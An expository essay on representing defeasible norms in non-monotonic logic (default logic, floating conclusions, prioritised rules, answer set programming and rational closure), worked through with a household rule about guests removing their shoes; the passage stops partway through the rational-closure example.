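# Representing defeasible norms and changing preferences in non-monotonic logic for AI systems

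## Why norms with exceptions do not fit classical logic

Non-monotonic logics are formal systems that let a reasoner withdraw a conclusion after learning something new. Such conclusions are called *defeasible*, meaning that they hold unless something counts against them. In classical logic, by contrast, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the standard example of a bird called Tweety. Birds usually fly, so we conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion, even though Tweety is still a bird and birds still usually fly.

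Social norms work much like the rule about birds. People who say that guests should take off their shoes do not mean every guest in every circumstance, and they would have trouble listing the exceptions in advance. AI researchers met this difficulty in the 1970s, when they tried to write down everyday knowledge for computers. The logics they built have since been used to write legal rules and social norms in a form that a program can use.

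### Norms, preferences, exceptions and violations

A norm is a standard that a group or a person holds about what one must, may or must not do. Setman and Kelly (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia, describe norms as social rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. Their examples include norms about theft, broken promises and how close to stand to someone in conversation. Some norms are also laws, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on, but unwritten norms can guide behaviour too.

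The word "norm" has two meanings that are easily confused. A *descriptive norm* is what people in a group usually do, while an *injunctive norm* is what they think one should do. The two conflict on a road where most drivers speed and most of them disapprove of speeding. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes a closely related distinction, described in a review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She distinguishes empirical expectations, about how others do and will behave, from normative expectations, about what others think one ought to do. On her account, a norm is a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they have such expectations.

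A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, and it need not involve a norm. For example, someone can prefer tea to coffee without thinking that anybody ought to drink tea. A *conditional preference* depends on other circumstances, as in Bicchieri's account, where people want to conform if others do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, views of this kind hold that behaviour matches normative beliefs only when people have both the conditional preference and the belief that others will conform.

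An *exception* is a case in which a norm does not apply, so departing from it is not wrong. A *violation* is a case in which the norm applies and someone breaks it. A guest standing on the carpet in shoes looks the same in both cases. Only a violation requires an apology, so a program that confuses the two will either demand apologies from people who owe none or excuse everyone.

### Shoes at the door

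One small example contains most of the difficulties. Ruth has people over, and the following holds:

- Guests take off their shoes on entering Ruth's home.
- A guest with a leg brace keeps them on. Ben, one of the guests, wears a leg brace.
- Ruth may say otherwise. If she tells a guest to leave the shoes on, the guest may do so.
- In Carl's home, across the street, guests keep their shoes on.
- A guest who has walked into Ruth's home with shoes on, and had no excuse, should apologise and take them off.
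- One day Ruth changes her mind about shoes in the house.

Ben's brace makes an exception, and so does Ruth's say-so, though hers depends on her authority over the house and she can grant it on the spot. Carl's guests are not exceptions to Ruth's norm at all, since it has no hold in his home. The apology is a duty that exists only because somebody has already failed in another duty. Ruth's change of mind is different again. Until then the norm has stood, whatever happened in the hallway; now the norm itself may go. (It may also be only her taste that changes, while the rule stays in force out of habit.)

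### What monotonicity is, and where it goes wrong

Let G be a set of premises, H any further premises and p a conclusion, and read the sign ⊢ as "yields". A logic is monotonic if this always holds:

if G ⊢ p, then G ∪ H ⊢ p

In the standard systems of mathematical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives two short arguments for this. The first concerns proofs. A proof from a set of premises G is a list of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines. Each line is still justified when premises are added, so the old proof is still a proof. The second concerns truth. G entails p if p is true in every model of G, that is, in every possible state of affairs in which all of G is true. Extra premises can only rule out models, so p is true in all that remain.

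This suits mathematics, where a theorem should stay proved. In the case of Ruth's hallway, let G consist of "every guest should take off their shoes" and "Ben is a guest". It follows that Ben should take off his shoes. If we add that Ben wears a leg brace, anyone who understands the norm will drop that conclusion. In a monotonic logic the conclusion still follows, because the same proof is still valid.

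Ben is still a guest and Ruth still has her rule, so she has given up no premise here. The encyclopedia article *Non-monotonic inference* (2005) includes this in its definition, which says that new information can lead a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion without retracting any of the original premises. When Ruth later changes her mind, she does drop a premise. A monotonic logic can handle that by removing the premise and starting again, though which premise to remove can be a hard, separate question.

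A reasoner may also withdraw a conclusion without learning anything new. Ruth might have known about the brace for years and think of it only when Ben bends down to his laces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these second thoughts, which come from going over information already at hand, from withdrawals forced by new information. Only withdrawals forced by new information break monotonicity, and they have received most of the attention.

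### Two repairs that fail

The two obvious ways to word Ruth's rules about guests more carefully do not make them fit classical logic. Reiter tried both on birds and penguins in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), and they failed there too.

The simplest course is to state the norm for everybody and put the exception next to it. Let off(x) mean that x should take off their shoes:

∀x (guest(x) → off(x))

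∀x (guest(x) ∧ brace(x) → ¬off(x))

The first line applies to all guests, and the second exempts any guest with a leg brace. Together they imply that no guest wears a leg brace, which two house rules should not be able to establish. When Ben arrives in his brace, it follows both that he should take off his shoes and that it is not the case that he should. In classical logic, any sentence follows from a contradiction, including that Ben owes Ruth money.

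The other rewording moves the exceptions inside the rule:

∀x (guest(x) ∧ ¬brace(x) ∧ ¬permitted(x) ∧ … → off(x))

The contradiction is gone, but the dots stand for exceptions that we cannot list in full. Someone may have a bandaged foot, there may be broken glass on the floor, or the "guest" may be a paramedic or a neighbour helping to carry a wardrobe. McCarthy calls this the *qualification problem* and illustrates it with crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. Marvin Minsky made the same objection to logic in a 1982 address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. McCarthy (1982) reports in *A Bird Can Fly* that Minsky's exceptions to the rule that birds fly included ostriches, penguins,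 dead birds and birds with casts on their wings.

Suppose, though, that a brace and Ruth's permission were the only possible exceptions. Anna arrives, and Ruth's household computer has a record only that she is a guest. To apply the rule to her, it must prove that she has neither a brace nor permission. It can't prove either from its records, so it can draw no conclusion about her. Reiter shows the same problem with Tweety. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we can't prove that she is neither a penguin nor an ostrich, so we can't prove that she flies. The rule is now safe for Ben, but the computer can't apply it to almost anyone else, and each exception Ruth adds is one more thing it must rule out.

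Replacing the list of exceptions with the single condition "unless abnormal" does not help. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, consider the rule that university professors teach unless they are abnormal. Department chairs, for example, do not teach. They think "abnormal" can rarely be defined exactly in practice. Even if it could, one would usually lack the information to prove that a particular professor, Jones, is not abnormal. Yet people conclude that Jones teaches when they know only that she is a professor, and they withdraw that conclusion if they learn that she chairs her department.

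Adding a premise that nothing unusual is going on tonight would make the rule apply to Anna, but it would also bring back the contradiction on the first evening she arrives with her leg in a brace. McCarthy discusses this move using the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals who must cross a river in one boat. An uncooperative solver proposes a bridge, then a helicopter, and then objects that the boat might leak. McCarthy thinks it would be cheating to write into the puzzle that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, since people manage without such a clause.

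He also considers the suggestion that probabilities would solve the problem. He answers that people form the normal picture of a situation before the sea monsters and helicopters occur to them, so at that stage they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. Norms add a further obstacle, because the probability that a guest at Ruth's takes off their shoes belongs to the descriptive norm. Even if nine guests in ten forget, all ten should still take off their shoes. The probability that a given guest is *exempt* would be more relevant, but it presupposes the missing account of what exempts people.

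Ruth needs a rule that she can apply using what she knows, and that stops applying when she learns of an exception. Erik Sandewall proposed one in 1972, in a paper that Brewka and colleagues count among the first on the subject. His rules have the form "A and Unless B ⇒ C", which means that you infer C if you have inferred A and cannot infer B. With "guest" for A, "brace" for B and "should take off their shoes" for C, the rule applies immediately to Anna but not to Ben. The conclusion about Anna depends partly on the absence of a brace from the record. If one is added, the conclusion no longer follows, so the reasoning is non-monotonic by design.

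### The work of 1980 and its use for law and ethics

When Sandewall wrote, some people argued that logic was irrelevant to artificial intelligence for this reason. Programmers had already built the missing step into their tools. Carl Hewitt's language Planner, for example, had an operator, *thnot*, which succeeded when an attempt at proof failed. But nobody had a worked-out theory of such inferences. Several theories then appeared at once, and in 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted an issue to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that issue is now regarded as the field's coming of age.

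John McCarthy's circumscription is a rule for conjecturing that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the facts. Applied to the rowboat, it permits the conjecture that nothing prevents using the boat except what follows from the facts. Raymond Reiter offered a logic built on default rules, which license a conclusion as long as nothing known blocks it. The report version of that work, *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979), treats conclusions reached by default as beliefs that later observations may well modify or overturn. The third contribution, by McDermott and Doyle, gave the field its name. The memo behind their paper, *Non-Monotonic Logic I* (McDermott and Doyle, 1978), defines non-monotonic systems as logics in which new axioms can invalidate old theorems. They had in mind processes that must act on incomplete information, make predictions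 and then revise them.

Israel (1980) argued in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic* that the motivation for non-monotonic logic confused questions of proof with questions about knowledge. The objection has some merit. It never strictly *followed* from the computer's records that Anna should take off her shoes. It was a sensible thing to believe, and one can stop believing something without any change in what follows from what. But a program that deals with guests still needs an exact account of which conclusions to hold and when to drop them, whether that account belongs to logic or to the theory of belief.

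Lawyers had used such rules for centuries. The word "defeasible" comes from legal drafting, where a condition of defeasance is a clause that can annul a contract or deed. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that offer and acceptance make a contract unless, for example, a party is a minor or drunk, or the contract is illegal. In ethics, W. D. Ross had described *prima facie* duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. Logicians developing the new logics could therefore take many ready-made examples from law and ethics. In a 1998 tutorial, Antoniou writes the presumption of innocence as a default rule that the accused is assumed innocent unless there is evidence to the contrary. He does the same with a German rule that the state usually expels foreigners who have committed a crime, with an exception for political refugees.

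Law also supplied ways to settle conflicts between rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two, *lex superior*, by which the higher-ranking law prevails, and *lex posterior*, by which the later one does. Similar principles apply in Ruth's household, where her word on the night outranks her standing rule and a new rule replaces the old one.

### The questions that the example raises

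A formal treatment of Ruth's hallway must specify whether Ben keeps his shoes on, and which conclusions a general rule and an exception support together when both are in force. It must also specify what happens when two rules conflict and neither has priority, and whether the rule about braces wins because it is narrower or only because someone has said that it wins. Finally, it must be able to record that Ben did nothing wrong, that another guest did, and that the other guest now owes an apology.

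Ruth's norm and Carl's must fit into one body of knowledge without contradicting each other. The representation must also distinguish between discovering that we misremembered Ruth's rule, Ruth repealing it, and Ruth coming to like shoes in the house. If she repeals the rule, it is not obvious whether last week's guest still owes her an apology.

Other questions concern the method as a whole: how much computing it takes, and which features of real norms no set of rules with exceptions can capture. In a rival approach, a program learns norms from examples of what people do and say, as language models do. Researchers can test whether such a program reaches the right conclusion about Ben, and whether it still does when nobody has mentioned the exception before.

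## Default rules and the sets of conclusions they support

Reiter's logic keeps classical logic for the facts and adds separate rules for what holds only by default. A *default theory* is a pair (W, D), in which W is a set of ordinary logical sentences that the reasoner treats as certain and D is a set of default rules. A default rule has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

A reasoner who believes a default rule's prerequisite may draw its conclusion if the justification is consistent with everything the reasoner believes. If a rule has several justifications, each must be consistent with those beliefs. The term "justification" is slightly misleading, since nobody has to give any grounds for it. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) states the condition negatively, so that the conclusion follows from the prerequisite unless one can prove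 that the justification is false.

Ruth's rule about shoes becomes

guest(x) : off(x) / off(x)

where off(x) again means that x should take off their shoes. If x is a guest, and nothing rules out that x should take off their shoes, then conclude that x should. Logicians call a default *normal* when its justification and its conclusion are the same, as they are here.

A default can rest on something other than what usually happens. TU Dresden's lecture notes *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) distinguish "children typically have parents" from "no-risk reasoning", such as the presumption of innocence. In no-risk reasoning, we draw a conclusion that may not be the most probable, because the alternative could be disastrous. Ruth's rule holds because it is her house, not because of frequency or caution.

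### From a guess to an extension

An *extension* is one coherent set of conclusions that the facts and defaults support. Extensions are awkward to define because whether a default may apply depends on what the reasoner ends up believing, which depends on which defaults apply. Reiter handles this circularity by guessing the whole final set and then testing it.

Let S be the guess. In the form given in *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning*, Γ(S) is the smallest set that meets three conditions:

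1. Γ(S) contains W.
2. Γ(S) contains everything that follows from it in classical logic.
3. If D contains a default α : β / γ, and α is in Γ(S), and ¬β is not in S, then γ is in Γ(S).

A set E is an extension if E = Γ(E). This means that checking the justifications against E, and then drawing every conclusion the rules allow, gives exactly E.

The reasoner checks only the justifications against the guess, and must derive the prerequisites starting from the facts. Suppose that the only rules are "if Anna should take off her shoes, so should Dan" and "if Dan should, so should Anna", and that we know nothing else about them. The guess that both should is consistent. But the reasoner cannot derive either prerequisite without first deriving the other, so Γ(S) contains neither conclusion and the guess fails.

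There is an equivalent definition in steps. Write Th(S) for everything that follows classically from S. Then E is an extension if it is the union of the sets E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, where

E₀ = W

Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ) ∪ {γ : D contains α : β / γ, with α in Eᵢ and ¬β not in E}

The last E in the second line has no subscript. As *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* points out, the steps refer to the extension they build. One therefore has to guess an extension first and then use the steps to check it.

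Ben is on the doorstep, and no one has noticed his leg brace yet. Let W contain guest(ben) and the exception, written as a plain fact: ∀x (brace(x) → ¬off(x)). Our guess is E = Th(W ∪ {off(ben)}). The set E₀ is W, which contains guest(ben). Since ¬off(ben) is not in E, the default applies and off(ben) goes into E₁. The later sets add only classical consequences, and the union of all the sets is E, so the guess was right. The smaller guess Th(W) fails because a reasoner must use every unblocked default. Nothing in Th(W) blocks this one, so Γ adds off(ben).

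Now Ben bends down and we add brace(ben) to W. The facts alone imply ¬off(ben), so the default can't apply, and the only extension is Th(W) for the enlarged W. We can no longer conclude that Ben should take off his shoes, even though W still contains every earlier fact. There is no contradiction, because Ruth's general rule is no longer a sentence in W. Anna has no brace on record, so she should still take off her shoes.

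This version has an odd side effect. Before anyone noticed the brace, the extension contained off(ben), and it also contained "whoever wears a brace need not take off their shoes". Together these imply ¬brace(ben). The household computer would have worked out the state of Ben's leg from a house rule! The culprit is the exception, because a classical "if … then" also runs backwards. Defaults run only forwards, so it is tempting to write the exception as a default too:

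brace(x) : ¬off(x) / ¬off(x)

### Two extensions, or none

That fixes the inference about Ben's leg but creates another problem. Ben is a guest in a brace, so he meets the prerequisites of both rules. Applying the shoe rule first gives off(ben), which blocks the brace rule, while applying the brace rule first gives ¬off(ben), which blocks the shoe rule. The theory therefore has two extensions, which differ on whether off(ben) holds, the one question we wanted to answer.

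The textbook case, the Nixon diamond, has the same structure. In *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (Horty, 2002), Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. One default says that Quakers are normally pacifists, and the other that Republicans normally are not. Whichever default applies first blocks the other, so there are two extensions, and they disagree about whether Nixon is a pacifist.

For Nixon this seems fair enough, since we have no reason to prefer either default. For Ben it does not, because everybody in the hallway understands that the brace rule is an exception to the shoe rule. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, observed that defaults which look normal one at a time can interact to give anomalous conclusions, and that one sometimes has to rewrite them in a form that is not normal. Ruth's rule could become

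guest(x) : off(x) ∧ ¬exempt(x) / off(x)

with the facts that anyone in a brace is exempt and that anyone with Ruth's permission is exempt. This may look like the classical rule with a list of exceptions inside it, which was useless for Anna. But here it is enough that Anna's being exempt does not follow from the record; nobody has to prove that she isn't. A new exception takes one more line and leaves the rule alone. The inference about Ben's leg does not come back, because the rule only assumes ¬exempt(ben) and never concludes it.

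Ben's one extension now contains neither off(ben) nor ¬off(ben). The brace is now an *undercutting defeater*, a reason to think that the rule does not apply to him, whereas in the earlier versions it was a *rebutting defeater*, a reason for the opposite conclusion. Exceptions to norms seem closer to undercutting. Piazza and Sabatini give a religious example of the same kind, the rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture) unless it is night.

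Reiter and Criscuolo (1981), in *On Interacting Defaults*, warn that theories containing rules of this form need not have an extension. The shortest example of such a theory has no facts and one default, which has an empty prerequisite and concludes ¬p if p is consistent. Suppose E is an extension. If E does not contain ¬p, then p is consistent with E, so the default applies and E must contain ¬p. If E does contain ¬p, the default can't apply, and nothing else could have put ¬p in E. Both cases are contradictory, so the theory has no extension.

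Default rules that are each sensible can together have no extension. For example, when Anna, Ben and Dora reach a heavy door together, Anna should hold it unless Ben does, Ben should hold it unless Dora does, and Dora should hold it unless Anna does. If we guess that Anna alone holds the door, then Dora does not, so Ben should, so Anna need not, and the guess fails. Every other guess fails in a similar way. Piazza and Sabatini use three defaults with this structure to illustrate Łukaszewicz's variant of default logic, which records the assumptions already made and blocks any default whose conclusion would contradict one of them. If Anna holds the door on the assumption that Ben does not, no later rule can make Ben hold it. This gives three extensions, each with one person holding the door.

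A theory in which all the defaults are normal has at least one extension. We can build one by going through the defaults in any order, applying each one whose prerequisite we have and whose conclusion is consistent with what we have so far. Each step assumes only that its own conclusion is consistent, and later steps may add nothing inconsistent with that conclusion, so no step can undermine an earlier one. Adding more normal defaults can enlarge an extension but not destroy it, a property that Reiter and Criscuolo call semi-monotonicity. Neither this property nor the guarantee of an extension holds in general for the more complicated rules.

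### Which extension to believe

When there are several extensions, a reasoner needs a policy for deciding what to conclude, and Horty considers three. The first is to pick one extension and accept what it contains. People often do this, but two reasoners with the same information could pick different extensions. The second is to accept whatever appears in at least one extension. For Nixon, this means accepting both that he is a pacifist and that he is not, but not the conjunction of the two, which is in neither extension. These two policies are *credulous*. The third, *sceptical* policy is to accept only what appears in every extension, which leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist.

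Scepticism does little harm when the question is what Nixon believed. It is harder to accept for norms, because a guest in the hallway has to either take their shoes off or keep them on. Piazza and Sabatini go further, arguing that credulity is necessary with norms because a sceptic would throw out viable obligations too early. Their argument is reasonable for a person who must act, but less persuasive for a household that wants to treat its guests alike, since one guest may settle on one extension and the next guest on the other.

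The sceptical policy is also less cautious than it sounds. Suppose Quakers tend to be doves, Republicans tend to be hawks, and doves and hawks are both politically extreme. Nixon, who is both a Quaker and a Republican, is a dove in one extension and a hawk in the other. He is politically extreme in both, so a sceptic should accept that he is. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta called such results *floating conclusions*. They thought a sceptic should accept any conclusion that every extension contains, even if the arguments for it conflict.

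Horty disagrees and offers a counterexample in which a man wants to put down a large deposit on a yacht. He will lose the deposit unless he inherits from one of his parents, who are both dying and have half a million dollars each. His brother writes that their father is leaving everything to the brother and their mother is leaving her money to the man. His sister, who is equally reliable, writes that their mother is leaving everything to the sister and their father is leaving his money to the man. With a default to believe each sibling, there are two extensions, and the man inherits half a million dollars in both. A sceptic who accepts floating conclusions would therefore conclude that he will inherit, and would pay the deposit.

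Horty would not pay the deposit, and neither would most of the people he asked, though he did no formal survey. At least one of the reliable siblings is wrong, so both may be, in which case the money is going to the brother and sister. If only the brother had written, paying the deposit would have been reasonable. In her letter, the sister also predicts an inheritance of half a million dollars, yet her letter makes the inheritance less certain. Horty argues that the usual sceptical policy depends on the assumption that one of the extensions must be right, which a sceptic need not accept. Default logic offers no easy way to be more careful, because an extension is a set of sentences with no record of the arguments behind them.

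One objection is that each letter contains two claims. If we give each claim its own default, there are four extensions, including one in which he inherits nothing, so the floating conclusion no longer follows. Horty calls this "wishful formalization", adjusting the input until the logic gives the answer we wanted. Another objection is that the example depends on the stakes, since many people would risk a one-dollar deposit. Horty finds this objection intriguing, but accepting it would require a logic to grade its conclusions by how well supported they are, whereas traditionally a conclusion either follows or doesn't.

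Prakken gives the main reply in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* (2002). He thinks that examples like the yacht contain information that the formalisation leaves out. If one witness says that the suspect stabbed the victim and another says that the suspect shot the victim, we hesitate to conclude that the suspect killed anybody, because witnesses who contradict each other both lose credibility. Once we formalise this as an undercutting rule, it blocks the inference from each testimony, and the floating conclusion no longer follows. Where the conflicting defaults do not discredit each other, Prakken would keep the conclusion. A man born in Holland with a Norwegian name is probably either Dutch or Norwegian, and probably likes ice skating either way. Prakken also mentions a judge with two conflicting interpretations of a legal norm. Both make the defendant liable, so the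 judge seems to have no need to choose between them.

Prakken's proposal comes close to what Horty called wishful, since it too changes the input to get a better output. Prakken sees the danger and says that the choice of formalisation must follow general principles, of which the one about contradictory witnesses is an example. He also has a complaint against Horty's own earlier system, which drops two equally strong arguments as soon as they collide. Let Dixon be a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago, where people tend to own guns, and let pacifists tend not to own them, with the rule about pacifists the stronger of the two. Horty's system drops the argument that Dixon is a pacifist when it meets the argument that he isn't. Nothing then opposes the rule about Chicago, so Dixon has a gun. A policy meant to be more sceptical has drawn a conclusion that the ordinary sceptic would not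 draw. (Prakken notes that other systems reject floating conclusions without this defect.)

Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, collected ten cases and concluded that one should accept floating conclusions by default. They make exceptions when the conflict discredits the sources, as with the witnesses, and when a compromise is possible from which the conclusion does not follow. If Mary works in Vancouver and her husband lives in Toronto, she very likely lives in one city or the other. If Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her husband works in Alexandria, Virginia, they may well both live in Washington, which is between the two. The defaults have the same form in both cases, so only knowledge of the geography can distinguish them. The evidence is soft, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, because they asked people, mostly academics, for their intuitions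 without running a proper study.

Schuster and colleagues end with a case in which intuition hardly matters. Police find stolen jewellery in a man's car, and he says he bought it. Stealing it and buying it are both crimes, so he is guilty of one or the other. They say a German court may convict him of the crime with the lesser penalty, while a Dutch court needs evidence of which crime he committed before it can convict him. So whether to accept a floating conclusion can depend on a norm that differs between legal systems.

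### Ranking the rules

Often there are rival extensions only because the program has not been given a ranking of the rules. A prioritised default theory supplies one. In the simplest version, the reasoner applies the highest-ranked applicable default at each step. If the brace rule ranks above the shoe rule, the reasoner concludes ¬off(ben) first, which blocks the shoe rule and leaves only one extension. What Ruth says on the night could rank above both rules.

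In Reiter's logic, the brace rule overrides the general rule only if somebody ranks it higher or writes the exemption into the general rule. Being narrower is not enough, because the definition of an extension does not include *specificity*, the principle that a rule about a narrower class overrides a rule about a wider one.

Working down the ranking one step at a time can also go wrong. Suppose Ruth's rule outranks her husband's, and his outranks their son's. The son wants every guest to go into the garden, the husband wants no one to wear shoes, and Ruth wants anyone who goes into the garden to wear shoes. Ruth's rule cannot apply at first because nothing yet implies that the guests should go into the garden. The husband's rule therefore applies first, followed by the son's. The son's rule supplies the prerequisite for Ruth's, but the husband's has already blocked Ruth's rule, so the guests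 should go into the garden without shoes. In another extension, they go out with shoes on, as the highest-ranking rule requires. The procedure misses this extension because it compares only the rules that are ready to apply at each step.

Prakken discusses a different odd result, which he takes from Horty. Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in department X have at least half a million. The narrower rule always has priority, so for a new employee in department X, the rule about the department defeats the rule about new employees. Nothing then blocks the general rule, and it follows that the new employee is a millionaire. Prakken agrees that this is wrong. He prefers to say explicitly that every new employee is an exception to the general rule, whether or not they are also an exception to the rule about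 new employees.

He does not want to ban the pattern, though, because with norms it can give the right answer. Take three principles of punishment in rising order of priority:

- For theft, up to six years in prison is acceptable.
- For theft out of poverty, more than three years is not acceptable.
- For theft during a riot, only more than four years is acceptable.

For a poor person who steals during a riot, the riot principle defeats the poverty principle and the general limit of six years still applies, so the sentence should be between four and six years. Prakken suggests that reasons about punishment outweigh one another without cancelling one another, whereas a statistic about new employees makes the statistic about all employees irrelevant to them. If he is right, representing a set of norms requires both a ranking and information about whether the higher rule outweighs the lower one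 or cancels it.

### The same norm as a program

Answer set programming (ASP) is a rule language with working solvers. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, have language models write programs in it, which a solver called clingo then runs. Ruth's norm takes three rules, followed here by what we know of two guests:

```
off(X) :- guest(X), not exempt(X).
exempt(X) :- brace(X).
exempt(X) :- permitted(X).

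guest(anna).  guest(ben).  brace(ben).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and X stands for anybody. In a rule "A if B, not C", as Ishay and Lee explain, `not C` means that the program cannot derive C, much like Sandewall's "Unless". It does not mean that C is false. So the language must define exactly what a program cannot derive.

A *stable model* is a set of conclusions that we find by testing a guess. We first guess the full set of atomic statements that hold. We then delete every rule that contains `not C` for some C in the guess, and remove the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The remaining rules contain no `not`, so we can apply them until nothing new appears. If the result is the same as the guess, the guess is a stable model.

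For this program, we guess the three facts together with `exempt(ben)` and `off(anna)`. We delete the shoe rule for Ben because the guess contains `exempt(ben)`. It does not contain `exempt(anna)`, so the shoe rule for Anna reduces to "`off(anna)` if `guest(anna)`". The remaining rules yield `exempt(ben)` from his brace and `off(anna)` from her being a guest, which matches our guess. No other guess passes the test. If Ruth tells Anna to leave her shoes on, we add `permitted(anna)`, and the only stable model no longer contains `off(anna)`.

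A program can again have no stable model or several. The single rule `p :- not p` has none. If we write the shoe rule and the brace rule so that each applies only when the other's conclusion is missing, the program about Ben has two stable models, and we can again reason sceptically or credulously across them. A programmer can add a constraint, which is a rule with nothing before the `:-`, to exclude every model that contains a forbidden combination. The solver then searches for the remaining models, which can take very long in the worst case.

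These parallels are exact. Each rule "A if B, not C" corresponds to the default

B : ¬C / A

A fact becomes a default with no prerequisite and no justification, and W is empty. A set of atoms is a stable model of the program exactly when its classical consequences form an extension of the default theory. Rules without `not`, such as the one that exempts people in braces, become defaults with no justification. They support inference only from condition to conclusion, so the rule can't be used to infer that someone who isn't exempt isn't wearing a brace. Default logic is more general than these programs, since its facts and rules may contain any classical formula, including "Anna or Dan has permission".

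The program's stable model lacks `off(ben)`, which means only that the program cannot derive that Ben should take off his shoes. To derive that he need not, it requires a second kind of negation, which clingo writes with a minus sign, and the rule `-off(X) :- exempt(X)`. The difference matters when the records are incomplete. If nobody has entered Ben's brace, the program treats him like Anna and concludes that he should take off his shoes.

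## Ranking situations by how normal they are

In Reiter's logic, someone has to specify that the brace rule overrides the shoe rule. A second family of logics gets this priority from ranking possible situations by how normal they are. A reasoner believes whatever is true in all the most normal situations that fit the known facts. If we know only that Ben is a guest, then in the most normal situations he has no brace and should take off his shoes. Once we see his brace, those situations no longer fit the facts. In the most normal situations that do, he may keep his shoes on.

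Yoav Shoham proposed a general theory of this kind in the 1980s. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, worked out which patterns of reasoning such orderings support. They write a |~ b to mean "if a, normally b". Someone who accepts a |~ b is willing to jump to the conclusion b on learning a.

### Preferential models and their rules

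A *preferential model* consists of a set of states and an ordering of them by how normal they are. Each state settles which basic sentences are true, and the ordering may leave some pairs of states uncompared. A state is a *minimal* a-state if a is true in it and in no more normal state. Then a |~ b holds if b is true in every minimal a-state. A technical condition, smoothness, ensures that the search for minimal states ends. The reasoning is non-monotonic because the most normal states with a guest in a brace need not be among the most normal states with a guest.

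Kraus and colleagues identified six rules that hold in every preferential model:

- *Reflexivity*: a |~ a. We believe the facts we start from.
- *Left logical equivalence*: if a and b are logically equivalent and a |~ c, then b |~ c. Rewording the facts changes nothing.
- *Right weakening*: if a |~ b and b logically implies c, then a |~ c. We expect whatever follows logically from what we expect.
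- *And*: if a |~ b and a |~ c, then a |~ b ∧ c. If we expect two things separately, we expect them together.
- *Or*: if a |~ c and b |~ c, then a ∨ b |~ c. If the party should be great if John comes, and also if Cathy comes, it should be great if at least one of them comes.
- *Cautious monotonicity*: if a |~ b and a |~ c, then a ∧ b |~ c. Learning something we already expected costs us no conclusions.

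These rules imply another, *cut*: if a |~ b and a ∧ b |~ c, then a |~ c. For example, suppose we expect rain tonight, and we expect the horse Fireball to win tomorrow if it rains. Then we expect Fireball to win. Kraus and colleagues proved that a set of statements of the form a |~ b obeys all six rules if and only if some preferential model generates it.

Default logic can violate cautious monotonicity. Suppose there are no facts and two defaults, "presume p" and "given p or q, presume not p". Only the first can apply initially, and it blocks the second, so the one extension contains p and therefore "p or q". Adding "p or q" as a fact lets the second default apply initially too, which creates a second extension containing not p. A sceptical reasoner, who accepts only what every extension contains, therefore stops believing p after confirming "p or q", which it had inferred from p.

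The list leaves out two familiar rules, transitivity and contraposition. Contraposition goes from "if a, normally b" to "if not b, normally not a". Adding either rule to the six would make the logic monotonic.

### Facts that make no difference

The six rules are too weak to use on their own. From "guests should take off their shoes", they do not let us infer that red-haired guests should, because red-haired guests are abnormal in some preferential models. Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, therefore require a seventh rule, *rational monotony*:

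if a |~ c holds and a |~ ¬b does not, then a ∧ b |~ c

Under rational monotony, a new fact can overturn a conclusion only if we expected that fact to be false. For example, if we expect a party to be great, but would not expect this if Peter came, then we must also expect Peter to stay away.

All seven rules hold together exactly when the statements come from a *ranked* model, in which every state has a level and lower levels are more normal. Lehmann and Magidor proved that accepting whatever holds in all ranked models of Ruth's rules yields only what the original six rules yield, so red-haired guests would again be a problem. One therefore has to pick a particular ranked model. Their choice, *rational closure*, treats every situation as being as normal as the rules allow. According to *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018), rational closure is commonly regarded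 as the basic form of inference from such rules, though not as the only acceptable one.

### Three house rules, ranked by hand

Let "off" mean that a visitor should take off their shoes and "greet" that they should greet the host. Ruth's household has three rules:

- the shoe rule: guest |~ off
- the greeting rule: guest |~ greet
- the brace rule: guest ∧ brace |~ ¬off

To find the ranks, we read the rules as "if … then" sentences without exceptions and check which conditions can be true while all the sentences hold. A guest without a brace who should take off their shoes and greet Ruth is consistent with all of them, so "guest" has rank 0, and so do the shoe and greeting rules. A guest in a brace is not, because the sentences imply that this guest both should and need not take off their shoes.

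We now drop the rules of rank 0 and repeat the consistency check. Only the brace rule remains, and a guest in a brace is consistent with it, so "guest ∧ brace" and the brace rule have rank 1. Once we drop the brace rule, no rules remain, so anything logically possible but still unranked has rank 2.

A statement a |~ b belongs to the rational closure if a has a lower rank than a ∧ ¬b. (It also belongs if a has no rank at all, which means that the rules make a impossible.) We can now check what follows about Ben:

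- "Guest ∧ brace" has rank 1.
- "Guest ∧ brace ∧ off" conflicts with the brace rule, so it has rank 2.
- Since 1 is less than 2, guest ∧ brace |~ ¬off belongs to the closure.

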